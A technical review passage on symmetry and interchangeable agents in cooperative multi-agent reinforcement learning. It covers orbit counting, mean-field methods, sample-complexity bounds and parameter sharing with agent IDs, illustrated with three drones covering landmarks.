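# Interchangeable agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: parameter sharing, coordination graphs and message passing compared

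## What it means for agents to be interchangeable

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once in the same environment and share a single reward, as when a fleet of warehouse robots earns a point for every shelf it delivers. The agents in a team are often interchangeable, meaning that they have the same sensors and the same moves, and the job stays the same if two of them trade places. A learning algorithm without this fact built in has to learn the same behaviour again for every arrangement of the same robots.

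The example is three identical drones that must cover three landmarks in a field, with one drone above each. This is a small case of Cooperative Navigation, a standard test task in which N agents cover N landmarks on a plane.

### One reward, several agents

Take a single drone first. Its *state* s is a full description of the situation: where the drone is and where the landmarks are. When the drone takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s' with probability T(s,a,s') and pays a reward R(s,a). A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions from states, with or without randomness. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more. The *value function* V^π(s) is the average return that π earns from state s. The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the average return from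 taking a first and following π afterwards. The best achievable values, V\* and Q\*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') V\*(s'), where V\*(s) = max_a Q\*(s,a).

Once Q\* is known, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) divides learning methods into value-based methods, such as Q-learning, which estimate Q\* from experience, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

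In 1996, Boutilier proposed the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) for teams. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and the same functions T and R, except that both now take the *joint action* a = (a₁, a₂, a₃). Every agent sees the whole state, so a central computer could treat the team as one agent that chooses joint actions. If each drone can hover or move one step in four directions, three drones have 5³ = 125 joint actions and ten drones have almost ten million.

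Real drones see only what their cameras show. The standard model for that case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function O, which gives the probability of each joint observation given the joint action and the resulting state. Drone i now chooses its action using only its own history hᵢ of actions and observations, so the team's policy is a product of local ones: π(a|h) = π₁(a₁|h₁) · π₂(a₂|h₂) · π₃(a₃|h₃).

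This makes the problem much harder. Finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time for a finite MDP but is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. To see why with a rough count, suppose each drone observes one bit (landmark below, or not) and the mission lasts three steps. Each drone can then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, which allows 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies per drone and about 480 trillion for the team.

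Most current methods deal with partial observation by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the positions of all three drones. After training, each drone acts only on its own observations. The alternatives are to keep one central controller throughout, which needs constant communication, or to have each agent learn independently from the start.

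### Reordering the drones

With the drones numbered 1, 2 and 3, the joint state is a list s = (s₁, s₂, s₃), where sᵢ is the position of drone i, and the landmarks are recorded separately. A permutation σ is a reordering of the three numbers. Applying one permutation after another gives a permutation, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it, so the permutations of n agents form a group, written Sₙ, with n! members. Three drones have six permutations: one that changes nothing, three that swap a pair, and two that move every drone one place along, with the drone at the end wrapping around. Ten drones have 3,628,800.

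Each permutation σ in the group acts on a joint state by moving the contents of slot i to slot σ(i), so (σs)_σ(i) = sᵢ. It acts on joint actions in the same way. The landmarks stay where they are.

Suppose the drones stand at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4) on a grid and the landmarks lie at (1,0), (4,1) and (0,3). Let the reward be minus the total distance, in grid steps, from each landmark to the drone nearest to it after the move. Each drone is one step from a landmark, so the best joint action is (east, north, south), which earns the maximum reward of 0. Now let σ swap drones 1 and 2. The new state σs is ((4,0), (0,0), (0,4)), the new joint action σa is (north, east, south), and the reward is again 0. To preserve the reward, σ has to reorder both the state and the action. If it reorders only the state and the drones still fly (east, north, south), drone 1 ends at (5,0), drone 2 ends at (0,1),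 and the reward falls to −4.

Two equations capture the symmetry. For every state, joint action and next state,

R(s,a) = R(σs,σa) and T(s,a,s') = T(σs,σa,σs').

If both conditions hold for every σ in Sₙ, then Sₙ is a symmetry group of the task. The drone task meets both. The distance from a landmark to its nearest drone does not depend on how the drones are numbered. If each motor independently carries out its move with probability 0.9, the probability that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is also the same under any numbering. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) states the two conditions in this form for any group of transformations, including rotations of the whole scene.

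An *orbit* is the set of all states that a group can turn into one another. The orbit of the state above contains six states. With two drones at the same point, it contains only three, because swapping those two changes nothing. With all three at the same point, it contains one.

A function f on such a list is *permutation invariant* if f(σx) = f(x), meaning that reordering the input doesn't change the output. The number of covered landmarks is an example. A function with one output per agent is *permutation equivariant* if f(σx) = σf(x), meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. The best joint action is equivariant, since π(s) = (east, north, south) and π(σs) = (north, east, south). In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) express the idea in terms of a third agent, whose action should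 not change when two others are swapped. Here, drone 3 flies south whether or not the first two drones are swapped. Each drone's choice is therefore invariant to the order of its teammates, and the team's list of choices is equivariant.

For a stochastic joint policy, the matching condition is π(σa|σs) = π(a|s). *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (2022) calls such a policy permutation invariant, because the probability does not change when σ permutes the state and action together. The same policy is equivariant when viewed as a map from states to actions.

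### Relabelling and physical exchange

The two equations can express either of two different facts, and it is easy to run them together.

*Relabelling* lists the same three drones in a different order without changing the drones themselves. The equations hold under relabelling exactly when each drone's entry contains everything that distinguishes it from the others. Suppose drone 2 has a worn motor that fails 30% of the time and the others fail 10% of the time. If sᵢ contains only a position, T depends on the slot number and the equations fail. If sᵢ also contains the failure rate, the rate moves with its drone and the equations hold, even though the drones differ.

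In a *physical exchange*, drones 1 and 2 actually swap positions and actions, but each keeps its own motor. The drones have to be alike for this to leave the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. For example, with drone 1 at (0,0) and the worn drone 2 at (4,0), the probability that the drone at (0,0) stalls and the other two move is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063. After the exchange, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243.

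Relabelling is enough to justify a network that ignores the order of its inputs, even for a mixed team, provided each entry includes the agent's type. Physical exchange justifies treating one drone's experience as another's. This requires that the agents have the same actions and possible observations, and that swapping them leaves the reward, the transitions and (in a Dec-POMDP) the observation probabilities unchanged. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines homogeneous agents by nearly the same conditions. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a finer breakdown, separating differences in what agents observe, how they respond to the world, how they affect it, what they aim for, and the policies they follow.

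The last item differs in kind from the others, because two physically identical drones may follow different policies. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between physical and behavioural differences.

Agents that share a reward are not necessarily interchangeable. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and both receive the reward r(a₁,a₂) = a₁. Only agent 1's action affects the reward, and swapping the agents would make it depend on agent 2's action instead.

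Their paper also loosens the definition in two ways. First, they give two agents the same type if some symmetry of the task maps one to the other, so types are the orbits of agents. This is a weaker requirement than being able to swap the agents freely. For example, suppose three drones have one-way radios, and drone 1 can transmit to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Moving every drone one place along this cycle preserves the pattern, so all three have the same type, but swapping only drones 1 and 2 reverses the direction of every link. Second, they prove that preserving T, O and R separately is sufficient but not necessary. They construct a two-stage game in which exchanging the agents changes some transition probabilities, yet every policy's values are exchanged in exactly the corresponding way. The separate conditions are still the ones a designer can check by inspection.

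### Which test tasks qualify

In *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) checked Cooperative Navigation against a formal definition that requires the symmetry to hold for every permutation of the agents. The agents have the same kind of local state (position, velocity, the landmarks) and the same actions, and neither the physics nor the coverage reward depends on how they are numbered. Each agent also sees the scene from its own position, so when two agents swap places, their views swap too. The team therefore meets the definition, as do a group of surveillance drones and an ice hockey side without its goalkeeper. A variant of the navigation task fails because half of its agents are small and fast and the other half are big and slow. *MASkillBlender* (2026) uses the same definition for teams of humanoid robots.

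Cooperative Navigation is one of the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) tasks, in which agents move around a simple two-dimensional world and have to coordinate. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each unit on one side of a battle from the video game StarCraft is a separate agent, and the goal is to destroy the enemy team. Some maps have squads of a single unit type, which Chen and colleagues count as homogeneous, and others mix types. *SMACv2* (2022) revises this benchmark. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), which *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes, robots on a grid fetch requested shelves, bring them to workstations and return them. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it, and the reward comes only with a completed delivery.

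These tasks differ considerably in difficulty. By 2023, existing algorithms did best on MPE and SMAC, so *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) concentrated on RWARE and a food-gathering game. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) moved on to RWARE's hard mode.

### How the idea developed

The formal study of symmetry in these models goes back to Zinkevich and Balch (2001), whose *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* covers both single agents and teams. They called policies that respect the interchangeability of agents "functionally homogeneous". The term that lasted, "anonymity", came from work on planning, where the task model is known in advance and the difficulty is computing a good policy.

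Varakantham, Adulyasak and Jaillet (2014), in *Decentralized Stochastic Planning with Anonymity in Interactions*, observed that many interactions depend on how many agents take part, not on which ones. In their example, each robot passing through a narrow corridor receives a penalty that grows with the number of robots inside. In their model, an agent's reward and transitions depend on its own state, its own action and the number of agents involved. They proved that if all agents start from the same probability distribution over states, there is an optimal solution in which every agent follows the same individual policy. The size of the optimisation problem therefore does not depend on the number of agents.

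Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer (2016), in *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming*, extended the idea to teams whose members interact along a network. They studied a disease spreading over a graph, where agents at some of the nodes decide whether to vaccinate. If every link has the same transmission rate β, an untreated healthy node with k infected neighbours falls ill with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ, whichever neighbours those are. A table over ten neighbours needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries to record which of them are infected, but only 11 to record how many. They kept this compact form through every step of an existing planning algorithm. On ten random graphs with 30 nodes, the time to solve the resulting optimisation problem fell to 16% of the original on average, with identical solutions, and a problem with 50 nodes and 25 agents could be solved for the first time.

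Anonymity in this sense is weaker than the symmetry of the three drones. It requires only that the influence on any one node not depend on the identities of its neighbours. Two nodes of a disease graph may have quite different neighbours, and exchanging them then changes the problem. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the stronger version for whole teams, where the team's configuration determines the reward and the next configuration regardless of the agents' identities.

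### Symmetric problems have symmetric solutions

Zinkevich and Balch proved the central theorem for fully observed MMDPs. If R and T satisfy the two conditions for a group of permutations σ, then V\*(σs) = V\*(s), Q\*(σs,σa) = Q\*(s,a), and at least one optimal joint policy satisfies π(σa|σs) = π(a|s).

The proof follows the standard way of computing optimal values step by step. Start with V₀(s) = 0 for all states, which is trivially symmetric. Suppose Vₖ is symmetric and compute the next round:

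Qₖ₊₁(σs,σa) = R(σs,σa) + γ Σ_s' T(σs,σa,s') Vₖ(s').

The sum runs over all states, so replacing s' by σu and summing over u only changes the order of the terms. The right-hand side becomes R(σs,σa) + γ Σ_u T(σs,σa,σu) Vₖ(σu). By the two conditions and the assumption about Vₖ, this equals R(s,a) + γ Σ_u T(s,a,u) Vₖ(u), which is Qₖ₊₁(s,a). Reordering also maps the set of joint actions onto itself, so the maximum over actions is the same at s and σs, and Vₖ₊₁ is symmetric too. For γ below 1, Vₖ and Qₖ converge to V\* and Q\*, which are therefore also symmetric.

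Because Q\* is symmetric, the optimal joint actions at σs are exactly the optimal joint actions at s, reordered by σ. A policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal joint actions in each state is therefore both optimal and symmetric. Averaging any optimal policy over all n! reorderings of the agents also gives a symmetric policy that uses only optimal joint actions.

So the drones can still do as well as possible if the search covers only symmetric joint policies. A learning algorithm can also treat the six states of an orbit as one, which reduces the data it needs by an amount that depends on the size of the team. This result holds for each state. Wang and Lawry point out that the average return from the start of an episode is also symmetric only if reordering the drones leaves the distribution of starting states unchanged.

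The theorem covers *joint* policies, which choose all three actions together, so it does not imply that three drones running identical separate policies can do equally well. If all three drones are at one point, equally far from the landmarks, every permutation of the drones leaves the state unchanged. A symmetric joint policy must then give each assignment of drones to landmarks the same probability as its reorderings. Choosing one of the six assignments at random meets this condition and covers all three landmarks every time, but the drones need a common random draw and each must know its own place in the list. Wang and Lawry leave common random signals out of their model, noting that such signals allow joint behaviour that no product of separate policies can represent. Three drones that each pick a landmark independently, with probability 1/3 for each, end up on different ones in 6 cases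 out of 27, or 22%. Without randomness they do worse. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) makes the point for two identical agents in a symmetric state, which can only take joint actions in which both do the same thing.

This affects how to read two of the results above. Chen and colleagues state that sharing one policy does not reduce performance in a homogeneous team. Their proof swaps agents i and j and equates the behaviour of i before the swap with that of j after it. If both agents have the same local state, the swap changes nothing, and this step forces the same action probabilities on both. The result therefore requires agents to be in distinct local states, which holds for drones launched from different pads but not from a single pad. The theorem of Varakantham and colleagues does allow identical individual policies from a common start, but their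 optimisation feeds the *expected* number of agents into the reward function. With thousands of agents and a few sites, this is a good approximation because the expected and actual shares nearly coincide. But three drones choosing among three landmarks at random put one drone on each landmark in expectation, so the optimisation treats this plan as a success even though it fails 78% of the time.

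## How much data the symmetry can save in theory

The number of orbits determines how much a learner that exploits the symmetry has to learn. This number can be found by elementary counting. The data is usually reduced by a factor well below the size of the permutation group.

### Counting orbits

If ten agents can each be in one of five local states, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways to assign states to agents. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each local state matters, for example (3, 0, 4, 1, 2). Each such list of counts can be drawn as ten circles for the agents, with four bars dividing them into five groups, so the example becomes `ooo||oooo|o|oo`. The positions of the four bars among the 14 symbols determine the counts, so there are C(14,4) = 1,001 unordered states.

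The saving is a factor of 9,765,625 / 1,001, or about 9,800. The often-quoted figure of n!, the size of the group, is only an upper bound, which here is 10! = 3,628,800. The size of an orbit is n! divided by the number of permutations that leave the state unchanged. In the example, agents in the same local state can trade places in 3! × 4! × 2! = 288 ways without changing the state, so the orbit has 12,600 members. An orbit has 10! members only when no two agents share a local state, which is impossible with ten agents and five local states.

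An action value also depends on the joint action. With two actions per agent, each agent has ten possible combinations of state and action, so there are 10¹⁰ ordered cases and C(19,9) = 92,378 unordered ones, a reduction by a factor of about 108,000. Only one orbit reaches the ceiling, the one with a single agent in each combination.

For n agents with m possibilities each, the saving equals n! × m/(m+1) × m/(m+2) × … × m/(m+n−1). It approaches n! when the possibilities far outnumber the agents.

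| Team | Ordered cases | Unordered cases | Saving | n! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 drones on a 10 × 10 grid | 1,000,000 | 171,700 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 10 agents, 5 local states | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 9,756 | 3,628,800 |
| 10 agents, 5 local states, 2 actions | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 | 108,251 | 3,628,800 |
| 10 agents on a 10 × 10 grid | 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 million | 3,628,800 |

### MF-PPO and the limit of very large teams

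In *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this count. They rederive the existence of a permutation-invariant optimal policy from the uniqueness of the Bellman equation's solution, and show that V^π and Q^π are invariant for every invariant policy π, optimal or not. Training relies on the second result. In an actor-critic method, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the value of the actor's current policy. That policy is far from optimal for most of training, so the symmetry of Q\* alone would not justify a critic that ignores the order of the agents.

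From one agent's point of view, the value of an invariant policy depends on its own state and on the share of its teammates in each local state. Li and colleagues use this to count the entries in a table for an invariant actor or critic:

|S| · |Ā| · Σₖ C(N−1, k−1) · C(|S|, k),

where N is the number of agents and k is the number of local states that at least one agent occupies. For ten agents and five local states, the sum is 5 + 90 + 360 + 420 + 126 = 1,001, as before. With |S| fixed, the table grows no faster than the polynomial N^|S|, against (|S||A|)^N for a table over ordered cases. A hundred agents with five local states have 4,598,126 unordered states and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ ordered ones.

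The set Ā contains rules that assign one action to each local state, and the whole team applies the same rule. With five local states and two actions, there are 32 such rules. Because agents in the same local state must act alike, some of the reduction comes from excluding joint actions rather than from symmetry.

In the limit of infinitely many agents, the shares of agents in each local state become a probability distribution d, and the problem becomes a *mean-field MDP* with state (s, d). The algorithm, mean-field proximal policy optimisation (MF-PPO), repeats two steps. It first fits the critic to the current policy. It then shifts probability towards actions with high critic values, while penalising large changes from the old policy, and trains the actor network to match the result. Both networks average over the agents, so the agents' order has no effect.

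Li and colleagues prove that after K rounds the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/√K. They claim that sample complexity is independent of team size because this bound contains no factor that grows with the number of agents. But the theorem holds only for large enough teams, with a number of agents of order K³, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds and 64 times as many agents. Teams must be this large because the networks get information about the distribution d only from the N agents present, which leaves an error that shrinks as N grows but that more training cannot remove.

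The other assumptions are also strong. The actor network's width must grow as K⁶, and the critic must be able to represent the value function of every policy the actor can express. Rewards must be bounded, and the training data must come from the current policy's long-run state distribution. The inputs must also be spread out, with no probability concentrated on single points. Five discrete local states violate this condition, so the counting argument and the convergence theorem apply to somewhat different tasks.

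The team ran experiments on two MPE tasks: Cooperative Navigation and a task in which the agents push a ball to a landmark. They compared an order-free critic with an ordinary network that takes the agents as an ordered list, with a graph-based critic and with a method that averages the other agents' actions. In navigation with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, the order-free critic learned faster or reached a higher reward than the alternatives, over five runs per method.

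These experiments support the critic well but the theorem only weakly. The actors were ordinary networks, and from 15 agents upwards the team replaced PPO with MADDPG because it learned faster. All critics also had about the same number of weights, so with 200 agents the ordinary critic's hidden layers had only 7 units, compared with 187 for the order-free critic. Part of the order-free critic's advantage at that size may therefore come from the ordinary critic's small hidden layers.

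### Bounds that depend on the number of orbits

Single-agent results about known symmetries apply to a team if a central controller sees the whole state and chooses the joint action. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) bounds the *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with acting optimally from the first episode.

Their first result concerns Q-learning with a table. Whenever the algorithm tries an action in some state, it updates every state-action pair in the same orbit. The regret bound then grows with the square root of the number of orbits of pairs, instead of the square root of the number of pairs. For the ten agents with two actions, the square root falls from 100,000 to 304, a factor of 329. Average regret per episode is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes needed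 to reach a given average falls by a factor of 108,000. Because the bound uses the orbit count directly, it stays correct when several agents share a local state.

The second result covers kernel methods, which estimate the value of a new situation from its similarity to earlier ones. A *kernel* k(z,z') measures that similarity, and averaging it over all the transformations in a group G gives an invariant kernel. Cioba and colleagues show that the regret bound then shrinks by a factor of |G|, provided that the invariant kernel can represent the rewards and transition probabilities. The bound for a table shrinks by at most √|G|, but the kernel bound is looser to begin with, because when applied to a table it grows with the number of pairs rather than with its square root.

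The kernel result also assumes that symmetry reduces the number of the kernel's basis functions by a factor of |G| throughout, which overstates the saving for permutations. If each of ten agents has a single coordinate, there are ten independent linear functions of the coordinates, and only the sum of the coordinates is invariant, up to scaling. Symmetry therefore reduces the number of linear functions by a factor of 10, while |G| is about 3.6 million. The averaging formula also requires 3,628,800 kernel evaluations to compare two situations of ten agents. The experiments used groups of two and eight transformations, and the invariant kernel had lower regret in all of them.

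Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. They apply a standard bound to a reduced task in which each orbit is a single state. If the group acts *freely*, meaning that only the identity leaves any state unchanged, the bound falls by a factor of |G|. They also give a similar lower bound. For continuous spaces, they replace the number of states with the number of small balls needed to cover the space.

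Agent permutations do not act freely, since swapping two agents in the same local state leaves the joint state unchanged. The general formula of Mazouz and colleagues divides the number of states by one orbit size and the number of actions by another. This fails for teams because orbits differ in size and because dividing states and actions separately discards the information about which agent takes which action. Ten agents with five local states and two actions each have 1,001 unordered joint states and 11 unordered joint actions. Multiplying these gives 11,011 state-action pairs, but the correct number is 92,378. An orbit of state-action pairs has at most |G| members, so multiplying a saving on states by a saving on actions counts the same symmetry twice.

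Their measured savings also differ from the factor |G|. On a ring of N positions with N rotations, the learner with built-in symmetry converged in 617 steps at N = 20, compared with 1,444 for the learner without it, a factor of 2.3. At N = 40 it took 2,157 steps compared with 177,334, a factor of 82. The bounds describe how the worst case grows with problem size, and they predict the gain in a particular run poorly.

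### Looking at only some of the teammates

Even the unordered table grows quickly when each agent has many local states. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024) reduce it further in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by learning a table for a smaller team of k agents. In their model, one global agent directs n identical local agents. When the full team acts, each local agent samples k−1 others at random and chooses its action as if they were the rest of the team. The loss relative to the optimum is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow with n. With k proportional to log n, the number of samples grows only as a power of log n.

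Merging orbits loses nothing, but sampling can make the policy worse, and the constants in its error bound are large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, each local agent has five states and two actions, the global agent has two actions, and n is very large. Then no policy can be more than 10 worse than the optimum. The bound of Anand and colleagues drops below 10 only when k reaches about 1,500, and a table for 1,500 agents would have about 10²³ entries even if it ignored their order. The result describes how the method scales, and it gives no useful guarantee for a team of ten.

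The model also requires the team's reward to be a term for the global agent plus the average of separate terms for the local agents. A local agent's next state can depend only on its own state, its own action and the global agent's state. The three drones do not fit this form, because the value of one drone's position depends on whether another drone already covers the landmark.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, let the global agent observe only k local agents at each step, and let each local agent observe only itself and the global agent. The algorithm alternately improves the global policy and the policy that all local agents share. It converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than a team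 optimum. If two players earn 10 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone earns nothing.

*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to agents that influence one another with different strengths. Each agent samples κ neighbours, and those with more influence on it are more likely to be sampled. The loss is of order 1/√κ relative to the best policy of the infinite-population model, not of the actual finite team.

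### Where the guarantees stop

The mean-field theorems mostly assume that exploration is already solved. The main result of Anand and colleagues assumes the learner can sample a next state for any state and action it chooses, although they also extend the method to historical data. The convergence rate for MF-PPO holds only if the states and actions of the optimal policy differ moderately, at most, from those the current policy produces. The table-based results do include exploration, but symmetry helps less there than the orbit count suggests. If ten robots must all press a button at the same moment, and each presses with probability 1/2, the team succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, whether or not the learner uses the fact that the robots are interchangeable.

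The counting argument is exact for any team size, but the saving is at most a factor of 2 for two agents and 6 for three. The mean-field results give large savings, but their errors are small only for large populations.

*Agents that are only roughly alike.* If the agents' differences are known, the unordered states can still be counted. Ten agents have 126 × 126 = 15,876 unordered states if they are five of one type and five of another, and 3,575 if one agent differs from the other nine. Both are far below the 9,765,625 ordered states. Small unknown differences are harder to handle, and Cioba and colleagues leave approximate symmetry to future work. As a simple case, suppose reordering the agents changes the reward by at most ε and leaves the transitions unchanged. Averaging the reward over all orderings gives a symmetric task whose reward is within ε of the true one, so the value of any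 policy shifts by at most ε/(1−γ). The best policy for the symmetric task is then at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the true optimum. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, but more data will not remove it.

*Partial observation.* Most of these bounds count joint states, which agents with local cameras do not see. Wang and Lawry note that earlier work by Braun and colleagues on partially observed teams needed both counting symmetry and a model that splits into identical factors to keep planning tractable as the number of agents grows. For example, with the three drones that have one-bit observations and three time steps, ignoring which drone holds which policy cuts the 480 trillion combinations only to about 79 trillion. Giving all three the same policy leaves 78,125, but rules out every plan in which the drones need different policies.

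## Parameter sharing: one network for every agent

A learner that treated all reorderings of a team as equivalent would save the full factor counted above. *Parameter sharing*, the most common technique in practice, saves only part of it. One network with a single set of weights θ computes every agent's policy, and often the value estimates as well.

### How the agents train one network

Before an episode, each of the three drones receives a copy of the same policy network. At every time step, drone i feeds its own observation oᵢ into its copy, which returns a probability for each of the five moves, and the drone draws a move from these probabilities. The drones don't need to communicate while they fly, and they can still act differently because their observations differ. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm pools the three records of observations, actions and rewards, computes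 one update to the shared weights θ and copies the new weights to all three drones.

The update is a sum over agents. Policy-gradient methods make a joint action more likely in proportion to its *advantage* A, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. The team's policy is a product of local policies, so its logarithm is a sum. Leaving out the discount factors, the gradient of the expected return J is

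∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σᵢ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢ|oᵢ) · A ].

If each drone had its own weights, the weights of drone i would receive only the i-th term. The shared weights receive all three terms, so their gradient is the sum of the gradients that three separate networks would receive if all three had the weights θ.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use an averaged form of this sum in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), now a standard baseline. For B time steps and n agents, the main part of the objective is

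L(θ) = (1/Bn) Σ_b Σᵢ min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ).

Here r is the ratio of the new probability to the old probability of the action agent i took at step b, and A is that agent's advantage estimate. The clipping removes any incentive to push r further than ε from 1. The shared critic is trained to minimise its squared error over the same Bn entries. Three drones produce 6,000 entries from 2,000 time steps, and ten drones produce 20,000.

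Value-based methods share parameters in the same way. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents store their transitions in one replay buffer of 100,000 entries, and each update of the single Q-network draws 64 entries from it, regardless of which agents they came from.

The number of weights in a shared network does not grow with the number of agents. Suppose each drone's observation has 30 numbers and the policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and five outputs. The network has 6,469 weights, including biases, whether there are three drones or 300. Separate networks for ten drones would have 64,690 weights in total.

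Two groups brought parameter sharing to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to three existing single-agent algorithms. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried three variants of one algorithm, sharing the actor and the critic, the actor alone, or the actor and part of the critic.

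### The symmetry that sharing guarantees

Let F be the map from the list of observations to the list of action distributions:

F(o₁, o₂, o₃) = (π_θ(o₁), π_θ(o₂), π_θ(o₃)).

This map is permutation equivariant. After a reordering σ, slot σ(i) holds oᵢ, and the network returns π_θ(oᵢ) there, so F(σo) = σF(o). This is true for any π_θ, including one with random weights before training.

This equivariance concerns lists of *observations*, while the symmetry of the task concerns states. The two match only if swapping two drones also swaps their observations and changes no one else's. Many environments break this condition because each observation lists the teammates by index. Take the earlier state, with drones at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), and let each drone see its own position followed by the other two in index order. (The landmarks come last, in a fixed order.) Swapping drones 1 and 2 has this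 effect:

| Drone | Input before the swap | Input after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | own (0,0); others (4,0), (0,4) | own (4,0); others (0,0), (0,4) |
| 2 | own (4,0); others (0,0), (0,4) | own (0,0); others (4,0), (0,4) |
| 3 | own (0,4); others (0,0), (4,0) | own (0,4); others (4,0), (0,0) |

Drones 1 and 2 have traded inputs, as they should. Drone 3 has not moved and its surroundings look the same, but its input has changed. Suppose the network's score for flying south is the x-coordinate of the second teammate minus that of the first, its score for hovering is 0 and its other scores are negative. Before the swap, the score for south is 4, so drone 3 flies south, towards its landmark. After the swap, the score is −4, so drone 3 hovers. The joint policy therefore depends on how the drones are numbered, even though they share weights.

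Parameter sharing leaves part of the symmetry to be learned. For one arrangement of the three drones at distinct points, the six numberings give each drone six different inputs, because it could occupy any of three positions and its teammates could be listed in two orders. Three separate networks must learn 18 responses in total. A shared network must learn six, or three if it also ignores the order of the teammates. For ten drones, the figures are 36,288,000, 3,628,800 and 10. With n drones, sharing reduces the count by a factor of n, and a further reduction by (n−1)! is available only to networks that ignore the order of their inputs.

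A shared critic has the same weakness if its input concatenates every agent's observation in a fixed order. Yu and colleagues found this input ineffective on SMAC, particularly on maps with many agents, although they attributed this to its length, not its ordering. They got better results by giving the critic a separate input for each agent, combining global information with that agent's own observation.

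### Agent IDs

Sharing has a drawback when agents should behave differently in situations that look the same. The usual remedy is an agent ID. Gupta and colleagues included the agent's index in the observation, so their policy has the form π_θ(a|o,m) for agent m. The most common version today is a *one-hot* ID, which for agent i is a list of n numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For example, drone 2 adds (0,1,0) to its observation.

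The first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and multiplying by a one-hot ID picks out one column. The first hidden layer therefore receives W·oᵢ + wᵢ, where W is common to all agents and wᵢ is specific to agent i. Everything after this layer is shared. In the network above, ten IDs add 640 weights, so the network now grows slowly with the size of the team. Some systems add the ID as a single number instead, which makes the agents' vectors multiples of a single vector, so agent 4's is twice agent 2's.

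*Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Terry and colleagues, contains the standard three-step proof that a single policy shared by all agents can be optimal if it receives each agent's ID as input.

1. With an ID attached, no observation that one agent can receive is possible for another. The observation sets are disjoint, so every observation ω has exactly one owner i.
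2. Take any collection of individual policies π₁, …, πₙ, for example an optimal one. Define a single policy π by π(a|ω) = πᵢ(a|ω), where i is the owner of ω, and give probability 0 to any action that agent i does not have.
3. Each agent that follows π behaves exactly as it did under its own policy, so the team earns the same return.

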